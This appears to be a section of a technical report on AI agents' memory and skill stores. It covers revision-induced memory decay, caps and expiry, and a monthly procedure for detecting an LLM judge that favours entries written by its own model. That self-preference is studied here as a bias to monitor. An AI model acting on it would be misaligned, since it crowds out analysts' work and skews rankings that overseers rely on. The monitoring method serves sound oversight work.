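True records reduce the false share more when they arrive early, because the memory is still small. Adding one true record to a memory of *n* records multiplies the false share by *n*/(*n* + 1). If 15 true records arrive first, the memory grows from 10 to 25 and the false share is multiplied by 10/25, falling from 90% to 36%. If they arrive last, the memory grows from 145 to 160 and the share is multiplied by 145/160, a reduction of 9%. Both memories end up with the same number of checked records, but early ones also influence every answer the agent writes afterward.

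With only 15 runs per cell, small differences in the table mean little. A larger test with 220 runs per schedule confirmed the order of the schedules for 45 checked records, but the gap between the early and late schedules was more than a third smaller than in the original runs.

Early checking takes no more of the analysts' time than late checking, but they must check queries before they know which questions will come up often. Each run followed a single topic, so "early" probably means early within each topic. When the shop adds a refunds table, for example, the analysts could write the first few refund queries themselves before the agent starts saving its own.

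None of these memory experiments used an LLM judge. They show how the rules handle errors that spread by copying, and a biased judge could change the results.

### Keeping the original records

Many systems have a model condense past work into general lessons and revise those lessons after each new task. These revisions should not overwrite the evidence behind the lessons.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested such revision on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles. They had GPT-5.4 build a memory from the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had solved without memory. Its accuracy fell to 53% after ten rounds when it revised the memory after each puzzle, but stayed at 100% when it wrote the memory from all the solutions at once.

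Choosing puzzles the model had already solved exaggerates the drop, since some of those successes may have been lucky. In a more informative repeat with ten full runs and 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of revision and 38.5% after ten.

To find out which part of the process does the damage, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same stream of solutions but restricted what it could do in an update:

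| Rule for updating the memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Hiding the old lessons helped a lot, which suggests that a flawed lesson distorts the ones written after it. Deleting lessons also helped, but editing them did not, perhaps because an edit can leave a distorted version of a bad lesson in place.

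Original records don't always work better than condensed memories. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, some condensed memories beat the full records for some models. Condensed memories can also still help after accuracy starts to fall. When Claude Sonnet 5 managed its own memory, its accuracy on the puzzles rose from 40% to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still better than with no memory.

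The main drawback of keeping full records is their length. In these tests, the full records went into the model's prompt, and a history that grows without limit will eventually stop fitting. A compromise is to store lessons separately from the records and link each lesson to its sources. If the agent shortens the analyst's note about warehouse test shipments, the status code is still available in the original. Keeping originals also keeps the agent's version from gradually replacing the analysts' work. But it doesn't ensure that the judge retrieves that work, and it preserves wrong records too.

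SkillDiff, a method from Guo and colleagues, also draws the agent's attention to what a rewrite would probably lose. As in the rewriting study, the model writes ten skills of its own. SkillDiff then puts a bold tag on each of the expert's items that appears in none of them, and adds a note at the top with an instruction to carry the tagged items into the plan as written. Removing the tags and the note restores the original file exactly.

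The gain on SkillsBench averaged 4.8 points, ranging from 1.1 for Qwen3.8-Flash to 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Luna. On 87 tasks, that is one to eleven extra tasks, so the smaller gains could be chance. Guo and colleagues compared tagged skills with untagged ones, so some of the benefit may come from the note rather than the choice of items. The method also requires ten generated skills and ten comparisons for each expert skill, and a different model would need its own set.

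### Caps, expiry and retirement

Deletion rules limit how long an entry can influence later work. *Library Drift* reports the best result for such rules. Zhang and colleagues limited their coding agent to 50 active skills and applied the retirement rule described earlier. The share of held-out problems the agent solved rose from 25.8% to 58.4%, with the latter figure averaged over the last 10 of 100 rounds.

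None of the eight variants removed the cap or the retirement rule entirely, so it is uncertain how much of this improvement comes from deletion. Doubling the cap to 100 skills hardly changed the average gain, but individual runs varied much more, gaining between 17 and 44 points. Removing a guide on how to write skills reduced the gain the most, from 32.8 points to 18.7. A store may therefore benefit more from better entries than from stricter deletion. The whole system took 6.5 hours per run, compared with 2.3 hours when the agent never used its skills.

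The result also depends on code tests, which reliably show whether a skill worked, and all the evidence comes from one model and one benchmark. If a biased judge decided which skills had succeeded, a cap could make matters worse. Suppose a cap of 50 applies to 60 skills, 30 written by the judge's own model and 30 by analysts. The skills are about equally good, but the judge favors its own model's work by more than the skills differ in quality. The cap will then remove ten skills, all written by analysts. Without a cap, those ten would rank lower, but a better judge could still find them later.

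Expiry by date does not rely on the judge, but the choice of date matters. A limit based on last use would never remove the March query if someone asks about monthly customers every few weeks. A limit based on when an entry was written would remove it, along with the analysts' correct queries. That limit also pushes the store toward full replacement, which made a small bias grow much faster in the simplest model of compounding. Expiry is safer if entries that someone has checked are exempt, or if the analysts keep adding new queries.

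### Monitoring a store for self-preference

All these rules have drawbacks, so developers need a way to tell whether a store has the problem. The procedure below checks for it using a fixed set of test questions and the hidden author field.

1. **Count.** Run the test questions and record how often the top result is an entry by the judge's own model.
2. **Match for quality.** Collect pairs of entries that answer the same question equally well, one by the judge's model and one by someone else. Have the judge rank each pair without names, in both orders.
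3. **Change the judge.** Have an unrelated model rank the same pairs and the same store.
4. **Repeat.** Do this every month, and also rerank a frozen copy of the store from the first month.

The quality ratings for the pairs have to come from a source other than the judge. Chae and colleagues matched selections whose overall scores, given earlier by the judge, were within a quarter of a point of each other. That worked for measuring the effect of labels, but here it would hide the bias. If the judge overrates its own work by a point, an entry it wrote is about a point worse than an entry with the same score that it didn't write.

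Suppose the shop's agent wrote half of the index, and a judge built on the same model ranks the results. The agent's queries come first in 140 of 200 test questions, or 70%. A raw win rate proves little, so the analysts check 100 pairs in which both queries are right and equally clear. The judge ranks the agent's query first in 62. A judge with no preference would do so in about 50, give or take 5, so the result is unlikely to be chance. An unrelated judge ranks the agent's query first in 53 of the same pairs.

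| Agent's query first, original judge | Agent's query first, unrelated judge | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 pairs | 50 of 100 pairs | The 70% share probably reflects better or more relevant queries |
| 62 of 100 pairs | 53 of 100 pairs | The original judge has a preference that the other doesn't share, possibly self-preference |
| 62 of 100 pairs | 61 of 100 pairs | Both judges like something about the agent's queries, such as their style, and changing judges won't help |

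The shop's result, in the middle row, still doesn't prove self-preference, because the original judge may favor short queries and the agent may write short ones. To check, the developers could replace the agent's query in each pair with an equally good one from another model, adapting the test that Roytburg and colleagues used for wrong answers. If the preference disappears, it probably depends on the author or on wording that only the agent uses. They should also repeat the comparison with pairs of equally wrong queries, since a judge can show no bias when the queries are good and still favor its own when they are wrong.

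The monthly figures help to separate a change in the judge from a change in the store. Suppose that after six months the agent's queries come first for 80% of the test questions. If the judge now prefers the agent's query in 75 of the 100 pairs, the judge has changed. If it still prefers the agent's query in about 62 pairs and ranks the frozen copy as before, the judge hasn't changed, and the increase comes from what the store has gained or lost. Only a parallel copy without the judge's verdicts, as described earlier, can show whether those verdicts caused the increase.

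At five minutes per query, checking the 100 pairs would take an analyst about 17 hours. The analysts can reuse the pairs every month, as long as nobody adds them to the agent's memory or to the examples in the judge's prompt.
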